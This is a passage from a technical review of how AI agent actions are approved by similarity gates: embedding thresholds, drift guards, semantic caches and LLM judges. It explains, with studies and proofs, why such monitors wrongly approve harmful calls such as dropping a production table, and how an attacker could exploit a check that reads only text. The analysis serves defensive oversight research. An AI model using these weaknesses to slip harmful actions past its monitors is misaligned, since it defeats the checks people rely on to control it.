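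Many systems leave out the arguments altogether. A retrieval system that chooses tools for an agent often embeds only each tool's name and description, since the arguments don't exist yet. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026), for example, uses embeddings of descriptions to find tools that resemble the correct one. If the agent in the shop has a single tool for running SQL, A, B, C and D all have the same tool name and description, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

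The embedded text can include a tool call's arguments. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a component that decides whether a proposed call is worth making. The component embeds the tool's name and arguments together with the original question, the agent's earlier reasoning and the results of previous calls, so an argument such as a table name would be a few tokens among hundreds.

### The cost of sensitivity to small edits

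An obvious remedy is to add near-misses to the training data, meaning pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in a negation, in who did what to whom, or in a spatial relation. In April 2026, Ralev and colleagues reported a test of this on four encoders. They trained one version of each on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of search questions with matching passages. For the other version, about a fifth of the examples were near-misses.

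They then tested both versions on search tasks from other collections, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant results near the top of the first ten. The version trained on near-misses did worse every time. Three small encoders lost 8 to 9% of their score, and a larger one, GTE-ModernBERT-base, lost 40%, falling from 0.543 to 0.324. The training did clearly lower the similarity scores between original sentences and their negated or spatially reversed versions, but the improvement for swapped roles was less clear.

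Ralev and colleagues explain the conflict with a geometric argument, which they adapt from work on image-text models and state only informally for text. Search works best when a sentence's vector is close to the vectors of its main words, and the best position for that is roughly their sum. But word order doesn't change a sum, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector. Distinguishing them requires moving at least one of their vectors away from the best position for search.

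The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The 40% figure comes from one encoder, and the training runs were short, typically about four minutes. Each near-miss example also used the same sentence as both q and p⁺, so the encoder learned to push near-misses away without learning from those examples to keep paraphrases close. A better mix of examples might reduce the loss.

Some of the lost detail is present in the token vectors before pooling. Ralev and colleagues also kept all these vectors and computed the cosine between every token of one text and every token of the other. A small network trained on this grid of scores could reliably reject near-misses, but a simpler method that averages each token's best match could not. The grid takes more computing than a single cosine, so they propose using it only on a shortlist produced by embeddings.

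### Encoders that respond to negation

Truong and colleagues tried to make MPNet more sensitive to negation without making it worse for other uses. They used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For example, "I will probably go to school" is a hedged version of "I will go to school". They then trained the model to place each sentence's embedding close to those of its hedged versions and far from those of its negated versions. In the resulting encoder, HedgeMPNet, the similarity score between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

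NevIR tests whether an encoder ranks two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries. The original encoder scored 8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The new one scored 41%, so it still failed on most items. The average over 56 general tasks fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but the average over the search tasks among them fell from 43.1 to 35.8, or 17% in relative terms. This larger drop is consistent with the conflict that Ralev and colleagues describe.

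Cao's method changes the similarity score without changing the encoder. It uses sample sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation, to find the dimensions that contribute more to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negation, and gives those dimensions more weight. With 200 training samples, the average result for eight encoders on the antonym-and-negation test rose from 59% to 74%. Search can still use the original vectors with no loss, but someone has to decide in advance which comparisons depend on negation.

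A query can also exclude something without negating a whole sentence, as in a request for an actor's films apart from one title. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) extracts the excluded part, computes its similarity to each document, and subtracts this from the main score. The method retrieves fewer unwanted documents, but a stronger penalty also removes some that the user wanted. A second score may be unavoidable. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that, in models that match text with images, contrastive training does nothing to make a single text vector reject a concept, and that corrections to the vector only dilute it.

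The problem persists in recent encoders. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six search collections. It tested two recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, against BM25, an older method that matches words without embeddings. Both encoders fared worse than BM25 on all six collections, by the benchmark's measure of ranking quality. On one collection, Qwen3's score fell by 0.27 and BM25's by 0.13.

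Even an encoder that handled negation perfectly might not separate A from B, because neither command contains a negation. Its developers would also need to train it on pairs that label `orders_test` and `orders_prod` as dissimilar, or on what commands did instead of how they are worded. Training on such pairs would teach it one shop's naming conventions, but another shop may keep its live orders in `orders_v2`.

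## How similarity thresholds are used to approve actions, and how often they err

A similarity gate turns the score directly into a decision, so if its encoder fails to capture a "not", the gate can approve an action that nobody wanted. The same mistake in a search engine ranks a page too highly, but the person reading the results can skip that page.

### How a gate decides

The simplest gate for an agent's calls has four steps:

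1. A developer writes a list of approved example calls. An encoder computes an embedding for each, and the gate stores the embeddings.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the encoder computes an embedding of its text.
3. The gate calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each stored one, and keeps the highest score.
4. If that score reaches the threshold, the gate allows the call. Otherwise it blocks the call or refers it to a person.

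In symbols, the gate allows a call x if

max over i of cos(E(x), E(eᵢ)) ≥ τ

where E is the encoder, the eᵢ are the approved examples and τ is the threshold. The state of the environment does not appear anywhere in the formula.

A gate can also block anything too similar to an example on a denied list. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, which screens user prompts to a language model, blocks a prompt if it is not similar enough to any allowed phrase or is too similar to a denied one. Both thresholds are 0.65 by default, and the documentation advises adjusting them "based on observed behavior". Its worked example uses four allowed phrases, such as "debug this function", to keep a coding assistant on topic.

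The steps in WSO2's guard work on any text, though the guard itself does not screen tool calls. Suppose the shop applied them to its agent's SQL commands, with the text of A as the only allowed example and the text of B as the only denied one. The scores below come from the worked example's made-up embeddings.

| Call | Score against A (allowed) | Score against B (denied) | Both thresholds at 0.65 | Deny threshold raised to 0.97 | Right decision |
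|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.96 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| B | 0.96 | 1.00 | Block | Block | Block |
| C | 1.00 | 0.96 | Block | Allow | Block |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | Block | Block | Block |

At the default thresholds, the gate blocks everything, including the harmless A, because A's wording is so close to B's. Raising the deny threshold to 0.97 gives three right decisions out of four, the one error being that C gets through. But a threshold that high catches little except exact copies of B. `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS orders_prod` destroys the same table, and if it scored 0.95 against B and 0.82 against A, it would pass both tests.

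Keeping an agent on topic is also less useful than keeping a chat assistant on topic, because the calls that users don't want are often on topic too. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) gave seven models requests in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and healthcare, and counted every tool call beyond the smallest set that would answer the request. An agent asked only for a balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history. Half of the excess calls were exploratory like this one, collecting more information from the same area as the request. People who reviewed 340 excess calls judged 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. *OVERACT* did not test a similarity gate, but one that compared each call with the user's request would probably have approved many of these calls.

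### A drift guard that approved everything

Agent systems often rewrite instructions, for instance when they summarize a long conversation. A drift guard is meant to check that the new version still means the same as the old one. It calculates the drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two versions, and raises an alert if the drift exceeds a cutoff.

Frias audited a drift guard from a production system in August 2026. Its cutoff was 0.4, so it accepted any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60. The audit used 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 that preserved it, and the guard accepted all of them. The 56 that broke the meaning, including the reversed study-drug instruction described earlier, scored between 0.832 and 0.9997.

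A badly set cutoff might explain this result, so Frias looked for a better one, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad rewrites caught and the share of good ones accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. Even with the cutoff tuned on the test data, the guard reached only 0.573 on one set of rewrites and 0.550 on the other. On the second set, the AUROC was 0.267, which means that a rewrite that broke the meaning scored as more similar than a faithful one in almost three-quarters of random pairings. The guard did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities or units, and it was close to guessing on negation.

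The scores are reversed because people usually reverse an instruction's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it in mostly new words. Frias measured overlap as the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. A developer who tests a gate on examples written this way can't tell whether the scores reflect meaning or wording.

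### Separating meaning from wording

To tell the two apart, Frias built a test that varied them independently. Each original sentence had four variants, which either kept or reversed its decision, in either close or distant wording. For an invented original, "Delete the test table after each run", the variants might be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Delete the test table after every run" | "Once a run ends, get rid of the scratch data" |
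| Opposite decision | "Keep the test table after each run" | "Once a run ends, the scratch data must stay" |

The 80 pairs came from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to tell whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Frias ran the pairs through nine encoder configurations, which were based on seven models and included the one from the production guard.

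All nine separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000. When the amount of shared wording was held fixed, their AUROCs for separating the same decision from the opposite one ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is no better than guessing.

The best encoders did well at distinguishing a reversal from a paraphrase that keeps just as much of the original wording, which is the comparison most relevant to a gate. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, had AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the second, so their embeddings clearly carry information about whether a decision has flipped. This also qualifies the evidence from headlines that scored closer to their negations than to their paraphrases, because those paraphrases also changed more words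 than the negations did. Frias found that once the wording was matched, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without that matching, reversals had moved it less in all 180 comparisons, which had at first led Frias to believe the opposite.

A fixed threshold discards much of this information. The best cutoffs for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording were 0.11 to 0.56 apart, depending on the encoder and task. Frias tested five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from real software and vendors' advice. Across all 90 combinations of configuration, threshold and task, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

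Even 0.700 would be poor for approving actions. Suppose a gate blocks 70% of harmful calls and allows 70% of harmless ones. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 calls are harmful, the gate allows three of them and blocks 297 harmless calls.

### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias then tested three repairs on two sets of rewrites. The second set was written in a separate session with no access to the first set or to the code. Guessing would give about 0.5 for every figure.

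Replacing the encoder with mxbai while keeping the gate gave an AUROC of 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second. A formula combining cosine similarity with word overlap, which Frias had predicted would pass, scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second. Faithful rewrites shared a different amount of wording with their originals in each set, so a correction suited to one did not suit the other. The third repair replaced the embeddings with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second.

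A developer who tested the combined formula only on the first set might have put it into use. Frias also read the test suites of four software components that use such gates and found no test case where two texts shared wording but called for different decisions.

The audit is small, with only ten pairs per task in each cell of the two-by-two test, so most of the individual confidence intervals include chance. One annotator labelled the data, and one language model generated the sentences, which are short software and clinical instructions. The separate writing session used an isolated AI session rather than an independent person. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end, and none of the texts were tool calls. The guard's result of catching 0 of 56 is therefore strong evidence about that guard but cannot give an error rate for gates in general. It is also unclear how common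 such gates are. A keyword search found 36 possible ones, and nine of the 11 that Frias opened were real.

Simpler measures of similarity can also produce both false negatives and false positives. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a classifier that used word-overlap scores instead of embeddings. It missed 8 of 19 agent outputs that passed a planted instruction (harmless in itself) on to later agents. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, and in nearly all of those 70 cases the user had asked the agent to quote a text or reuse a template.

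### Reusing cached answers

A semantic cache stores past questions with their answers. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the old answer without running the model. Researchers have measured this kind of gate on far more data than the others. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) replayed about 210,000 requests from two public collections, one of chat messages and one of web searches.

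| Threshold | Chat: answered from cache | Chat: wrong answer | Search: answered from cache | Search: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

The percentages are shares of all requests. Raising the threshold reduces errors but also loses most of the savings, especially for searches. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found the collections' labels unreliable for very similar questions.

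A strict threshold worked better in another test. In *Beyond Query Similarity*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,225 pairs of requests to test reuse when something relevant to safety changes, such as a user's authorization or the result of a tool call. With a threshold of 0.70, 21.2% of the answers that the cache reused were unsafe for the new request. At 0.90, 10.4% were unsafe. With a different cache and a threshold of 0.99, only 0.8% were unsafe, and the cache still reused safe answers for 38.5% of requests, compared with 43.4% at 0.70. A strict threshold seems to prevent little safe reuse when most of the requests that could safely share an answer are nearly word-for-word repeats, but a great deal when people ask the same thing in many ways.

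Agents' requests are hard to distinguish by similarity because they often have the same wording except for one detail. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, by Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), concerns agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. Questions about a sensor on "Chiller 6" and the same sensor on "Chiller 9" get similar embeddings but need different tool calls. The answer to a question about a work order's status changes once someone closes the order, even though the text of the question stays the same. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), the instructions followed a template and differed in details such as the item and its price. Every answer that a standard similarity cache reused for them was wrong.

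No threshold can fix such cases, just as none could admit A and stop C. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the same point about any request that needs a new answer but scores at least as high as one that doesn't.

Caching the results of calls that change state causes a further problem. *TVCACHE* (2026) notes that semantic caching assumes a stateless link between prompt and response, so it does not directly suit tool calls that may modify state. Suppose a cache with a threshold of 0.90 has stored the success message from A. If the agent then proposes B, which scores 0.96, the cache returns that message and B never runs. The orders survive by chance, but the agent now has a false record of what it has done.

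### Adding a second check

Xin and Abouelseoud also tested a cache with three zones. It reused an answer if the similarity was at least 0.97, used the main model to generate a new one if the similarity was below a lower limit, and sent questions in between to a second model that judged whether the old answer fitted the new question. A perfect judge would have allowed up to 20.6 percentage points more reuse for chat, and 27.9 for search, with no more errors than a plain threshold.

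A small ready-made judge added only 0.9 to 3.1 points for chat, and for search it did worse than a plain threshold at five of six settings. After training on labelled examples from the same kind of traffic, the judge beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings tested across three collections, by up to 6.9 points. But training hurt results on several years of real customer-support messages, where the share of correct matches drifted over time.

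Pan and colleagues built a more specific second check into their system, SafeCache. It uses similarity to find a stored answer, then lists the conditions under which that answer is safe and compares them with the new request. An explicit contradiction, such as a user who is no longer authorized, rules out reusing the answer directly. Depending on its settings, 0.2 to 0.4% of the answers SafeCache reused were unsafe, and it reused about as many safe answers as the similarity caches did. Without the contradiction check, the unsafe share rose from 0.37% to 0.94%, and safe reuse dropped from 40.2% to 31.9% of requests. The check works only if the system has the user's current authorization and the latest tool results, which the test supplied as context.

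### Retrieving the rule that applies

A system can also use similarity to find the relevant rule and leave the decision to something else. In the shop, a search with the text of B might find the rule "Nobody may drop a production table without the owner's approval". A second model would then read the rule, the proposed call and any evidence the agent had collected, and decide.

In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested this arrangement on simulated airline customer service. A small language model decided whether an agent's next action should be allowed, checked further or refused. For each of 85 decisions, a retrieval system searched 122 statements for the governing rule. It ranked the right rule first only 7% of the time.

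The decisions worsened less than this suggests. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three possible decisions equally.

| Statement given to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The right rule | 0.60 |
| The top search result | 0.58 |
| A random wrong statement | 0.32 |
| None | 0.21 |

The search results were plainly better than random statements, but it isn't clear why. An annotator judged that 59 of the 79 wrong results did not apply to the case. They matched its general context better than random statements did, and they were about twice as long, which may have helped. The comparison with the right rule is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 worse to 0.21 better, so the search results could still be seriously worse than the right rule.

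Even with the right rule, a score of 0.60 would be too low for approving deletions. If the model approves a call based on a rule that doesn't apply, the shop will have trouble explaining the decision, even if it was correct.

### Language models as judges of the pair

A gate could ask a language model whether two calls are equivalent, instead of comparing their embeddings. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label pairs of actions as equivalent, contradictory or neutral, in order to measure whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task. To check the labels, they sorted pairs of tool calls by whether the tools and arguments matched.

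| Pair of calls | Number | Equivalent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0% | 100% |

This removes one weakness of embeddings, since GPT-4.1 rarely missed a changed argument. Its labels matched a person's in 29 of 30 pairs. Other large language models gave the same label as GPT-4.1 at least 95% of the time, but a smaller model built for natural language inference did so for only 41.6% of pairs. Frias's third repair also used a natural language inference model, so that repair's failure may not extend to large language models.

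However, the labels mark only whether actions differ, not whether they cause harm. Looking up order 41 and looking up order 42 are different calls, but both are harmless. If an agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run and reverses the order in another, the first two steps count as contradictions even though the trip is the same.

In the worked example, such a judge would probably label A and B contradictory, so a gate that required equivalence with A would block B. It would probably call B and D contradictory too, although they destroy the same rows. It would almost certainly label A and C equivalent, so the gate would let C through. The gate would also block nearly every new call, since few would match an approved example exactly. A plain comparison of the tool name and arguments would then do almost the same job with far less computation.

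### Where similarity is useful

Similarity works best where a mistake does little harm or a later step can correct it, as when finding candidates. Merchant and colleagues used embeddings only to shortlist stored answers, and a second model chose among them. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. The published precision was 0.75, meaning that 9 of the 36 answers their cache reused belonged to a different question.

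Similarity scores are also useful for grouping calls. After an incident, a reviewer may want to find every logged call that resembles the one that caused the damage. A search for calls similar to B would return A and C, and perhaps D with a lower score. The reviewer can then check what each one did, and loses only a few minutes on irrelevant ones. Letting software act on the groups is riskier. Frias tested a filter from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, that removes documents as redundant when they score 0.95 or more against another. The filter discarded the document that disagreed in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder.

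Embeddings take little compute, so they can also be used to select which cases get a slower check. They are sometimes better at this than a more elaborate model. Among matches with middling scores in Xin and Abouelseoud's search data, the top 5% by similarity were correct 73.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the untrained judge's top 5%.

For an agent's calls, it is safer to use similarity scores only to decide which calls need closer examination. A low score against everything on record is a good reason to run a second check, and would flag D, but a high score is a poor reason to skip that check, because B and C both score high. A cache that skips it will sometimes return a wrong answer, which the user may notice and correct. A call that can delete data needs the second check whatever its score.

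## Why the text of a call cannot settle what it will do

A similarity gate that approves A will probably also approve B and C, but the two mistakes have different causes. B's text differs from A's in the table name, and a better encoder could give that difference more weight. But because C's text is identical to A's, no method that reads only the text can be right about both A and C.

### Differences that appear in the text

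Training can reduce mistakes like the approval of B. After Xin and Abouelseoud trained their cache's judge on labelled examples, its AUROC on new borderline matches rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for chat and from 0.60 to 0.71 for search. The judge read the same texts as before, so the untrained version had missed information in them. The strongest encoders in Frias's audit could often tell a reversed instruction from a paraphrase, which also suggests that the text contains information weaker models miss.

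*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests agents in physical surroundings, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. A hazard is "instruction-explicit" if the instruction and general knowledge are enough to tell that following the instruction is unsafe. It is "environment-grounded" if the agent must also observe the scene to tell. In one test, a user asks the agent to turn on a switch, and the switch powers a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk.

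By these definitions, the danger of B is mostly instruction-explicit, since anyone who knows what "prod" means can suspect it. The danger of C is environment-grounded. According to the paper, existing safety tests for such agents consist almost entirely of instruction-explicit cases, so a check could pass those tests and still approve C.

### Identical texts with different effects

Xiao proves that a classifier's average accuracy is always 1/2 on a pair of cases like A and C, where it receives exactly the same text but should allow one action and block the other. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. A randomized classifier allows the action with the same probability p in both cases, so it is right with probability p in one and 1 − p in the other, which average to 1/2. For example, a check that allows the text of A 90% of the time is right about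 A 90% of the time and about C 10% of the time.

Xiao's proposition concerns authorization, but the same proof works if the right answer depends on harm. The limit applies to any classifier that sees only the command, whether it is an embedding, a list of forbidden words, the largest language model or an experienced database administrator.

Xiao illustrated this with 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the retrieved record and the proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. Giving the same answer every time was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while consulting the policy was right in all of them. These results follow from how the pairs were built, so they don't show how often such pairs occur in practice.

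The figure of 1/2 applies only when both situations are equally common. If `orders_test` holds live orders on one day in a hundred, a gate that always approves `DROP TABLE orders_test` is right 99% of the time. In general, if a fraction q of calls with the same text do harm, any check based only on that text has an error rate of at least the smaller of q and 1 − q on those calls.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the argument from single pairs to whole systems. For any fixed set of information, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the best trade-off that any rule or combination of rules can achieve between blocking harmless calls and missing harmful ones. More information can improve this trade-off but never worsens it.

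Knowing where an instruction came from helps only if the judge can use that information. Ray took 123 calls from AgentDojo, a test of agents that encounter planted instructions, and made two versions of each. Both had the same call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A score based on the call alone gets 0.5 by design. When the judges could also see where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized version as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs. The rate was 56.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

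*SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of cases in which the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action are the same, but a single fact about the state makes the action safe in one case and unsafe in the other. A check has to get that fact from somewhere other than the call, such as a database query.

### A good AUROC against the wrong label

A developer who doesn't know what each logged call did may test a check against an easier label, such as whether a reviewer thought the call resembled an approved one. Xiao's other proposition shows that even a perfect AUROC against such a proxy label doesn't guarantee any particular AUROC against the real target.

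The proof constructs a bad case in which the calls have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is positive for every score above 0.5. Every positive then outranks every negative, so the AUROC against the proxy label is 1. For each call, a biased coin toss determines whether the real label matches the proxy label, which it does with probability a.

A real positive now has a score in the upper half with probability a, and a real negative with probability 1 − a. If we pick one of each at random, the positive is in the upper half and the negative in the lower half with probability a², and the positive always wins. They are in the same half with probability 2a(1 − a), and the positive wins half of those comparisons. Adding these up gives

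AUROC = a² + a(1 − a) = a

If a is 0.3, the AUROC against the real label is 0.3, which is worse than guessing. If a is 0, the ranking is backwards. The scores are the same in every case, and their AUROC against the proxy label is always perfect. The classifier in Xiao's experiment had an AUROC of 0.998 against labels based on a fixed phrase, but only 0.53 at separating outputs that actually passed on the planted instruction from legitimate replies, though the two tests differed in their texts as well as their labels.

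Performance does transfer if the scores of the two groups of positives have nearly the same distribution, and likewise for the negatives. Xiao measures the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of scores. If this distance is at most ε₊ for the positives and ε₋ for the negatives, then

|AUROC(real) − AUROC(proxy)| ≤ ε₊ + ε₋

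The bound holds because AUROC is an average of comparisons, each scored from 0 to 1, so replacing one group of positives with the other can change it by at most ε₊. The same holds for the negatives. With distances of 0.02 and 0.03, an AUROC of 0.95 against the proxy label implies at least 0.90 against the real one. But estimating the distances requires a sample of calls with both labels, and a developer who has that sample can measure the real AUROC directly.

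Even the real AUROC doesn't determine how a gate will perform at a chosen threshold. Ray tested 23 models as judges of 132 instructions, 35 of which were violations. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, had an AUROC of 0.813, but it blocked 78% of the harmless instructions when its threshold was calibrated to miss at most 10% of violations. The threshold had to be conservative because there were so few violations to calibrate on, so a larger sample might give a less drastic one.

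### When similarity would be a sound proxy

Inferring harm from similarity is valid if a small change in the embedding can make only a small difference to the harm. In symbols, for any two calls x and y,

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

where h is the harm a call does, d is the distance between the two embeddings (for instance, 1 minus their cosine) and L is a constant. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If it holds with a small L, any call close to a harmless example is itself nearly harmless.

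A similar condition justifies the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, assumes that the probability of a positive label changes by at most c times the distance between two cases, and proves that

expected error ≤ 2 × (lowest possible error) + c × (expected distance to the nearest example)

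The factor of 2 arises because either the new case or the stored one may be an exception. If 1% of runs with the same text do harm, the best strategy is to always guess "harmless", and that guess is wrong 1% of the time. A label copied from a randomly chosen earlier run is wrong just under 2% of the time.

Confusing A with B adds to the distance term of this bound, because c must be large if the probability of harm differs sharply between two nearby texts. More examples can reduce this error, as can an encoder that places the two texts further apart. Confusing A with C adds to the lowest possible error, which no number of examples can reduce.

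Even the distance term can shrink very slowly. In Cesa-Bianchi's final bound, halving this term takes 2²⁵⁷ times as many examples for embeddings with 256 numbers, the size used by the production system that Frias audited. That is a worst case over every possible distribution. Real texts probably occupy a small part of the space, so a gate would need far fewer examples.

Suppose B costs the shop $500,000 and A costs nothing. Their cosine in the worked example is 0.96, so the distance between them is 0.04, and L must be at least 500,000 / 0.04, or $12.5 million per unit of distance. The condition can hold with that L, but it then guarantees a loss below $5 only for calls whose cosine with a harmless example exceeds 0.9999996, which excludes almost everything except exact copies.

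No value of L satisfies the condition for A and C. Their distance is 0, so the right-hand side is always 0, but their harms differ by the value of the lost orders. One way to satisfy the condition is to define h as the average harm of a text over all the states in which it runs, which gives A and C the same value. If C also costs $500,000 and occurs in one run out of a hundred, that value is $5,000. But no single run costs $5,000, and the shop can't use the average to tell which run will destroy its orders.

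The same problem arises in code. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) assumes a Lipschitz condition for a component that scores reasoning steps. It acknowledges that changing one token can make a correct program incorrect, but justifies the assumption on the grounds that embeddings have a smoother geometry than tokens. This smoothness is a drawback for a check on harm, because the closer an encoder places a harmless call and a harmful one, the larger the Lipschitz constant L has to be.

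Some evidence suggests that distances between embeddings of real actions are a poor guide to how much the actions differ. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) compared 5,931 candidate actions with the correct action for each task. Candidates two procedural changes away from the correct action had a slightly higher median cosine similarity to it (0.333) than those one change away (0.310). Unrelated candidates had a lower median (0.237), but more than a fifth of them scored above the median for candidates one change away. These figures come from a single small encoder, MiniLM.

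A similarity measure built for the task might do better than a general-purpose text embedding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses a Lipschitz condition to require a classifier to treat similar people similarly. The measure of similarity is specific to the decision at hand, such as how alike two people are in creditworthiness, and ideally expresses the ground truth. The paper describes justifying access to such a measure as one of the most challenging parts of its approach, and using a general-purpose embedding skips that step.

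### What Rice's theorem implies

Agents also write and run whole programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide from a program's text, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm answers this for every computation. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it without touching the database, then deletes the table orders_prod. The program deletes the table exactly when the computation finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program would delete orders_prod would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version about the actions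 a program performs instead of the result it returns, since a program can delete a table and then run forever without returning a result.

The theorem also applies to comparisons, because having the same effects as a given program is itself a property of behaviour. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether their effects match, so a perfect, universal score for similarity of effects is impossible.

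Some writers go further. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that anyone who gives an agent a general-purpose programming language, then tries to govern the agent by analysing its programs, is attempting something that Rice proved impossible. That is correct if the analysis must give the right answer for every program. But a useful check can settle for less:

- It can refuse any program it cannot clear, at the cost of blocking some harmless ones.
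- It can accept only programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps, and run a copy of each to see what it does.
- It can make occasional mistakes. As Amer and colleagues point out, the theorem sets no minimum for a check's average error.

Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can stop a running program just before it performs any action on a fixed list, without predicting anything. The monitor must see every action and be able to stop it. This works for actions that are always harmful, but a list that includes `DROP TABLE orders_test` stops A as well as C.

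Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, finds that running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it performs, but no procedure can certify every program that never performs one. If there is a time limit, a gatekeeper can settle the question by running the program in isolation until the limit. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, making any early verdict wrong. Such programs are contrived, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases come mainly from adversaries.

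Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and has unlimited time, so the remaining obstacle is "computational, not informational". In A and C, the obstacle is missing information. Working out what `DROP TABLE orders_test` does takes almost no computation, but whether it does harm depends on a fact that isn't in the text. Even a perfect program analyser could report only that the command deletes whatever `orders_test` contains.

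### The cost of rare errors

The value of a similarity gate depends on the cost of its errors as well as their frequency. The best argument for such gates, that similar actions usually have similar effects, concerns only the frequency. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 deletions, ten of which would erase production data at a cost of $500,000 each. Blocking a harmless deletion costs $5 of someone's time.

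| Policy | Correct decisions | Harmful deletions allowed | Harmless deletions blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 99.9% | 10 | 0 | $5,000,000 |
| Block the ten harmful deletions and 5% of the harmless ones | 95.0% | 0 | About 500 | About $2,500 |
| Block everything | 0.1% | 0 | 9,990 | $49,950 |

Approving everything is the most accurate policy but causes by far the largest losses. They are about a hundred times the losses from blocking everything, even though blocking is almost always the wrong decision. Given the losses from each kind of error, a deletion is worth blocking whenever its chance of doing harm exceeds about 1 in 100,000. Knowing that similar deletions are "usually" harmless is far too weak as evidence that the risk is below that threshold.

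The middle policy is cheap only because it catches all ten. If it missed one, it would cost about $502,500, but its accuracy would still round to 95.0%.

A gate that reads only text may be unable to catch all ten so cheaply. Suppose four of them are cases like C, with the same text as 6,000 harmless deletions. Approving every call with that text loses $2 million. Blocking them all costs about $30,000, but the agent can then no longer do its routine cleaning without a person.

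These results depend on the cost of a false alarm. If each blocked deletion cost $500 because it held up other work, the middle policy would cost about $250,000, still a twentieth of the cost of approving everything. Blocking everything would cost almost exactly as much as approving everything.

The example also treats harmful calls as accidents. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss when someone is trying to cause them. If a share α of calls comes from an attacker, who gets a harmful call past the check with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then the expected loss per call is at least α × σ × λ. With one call in 10,000 from an attacker, a success rate of one half and a loss of $500,000, the bound is $25 per call, or $250,000 over 10,000 calls, however accurate the check is on ordinary traffic. If the check uses only the text of a call, an attacker who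 can redirect live orders into orders_test doesn't need an unusual command, because the agent's next routine cleanup will delete those orders.

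## Measuring the similarity of actions by their effects

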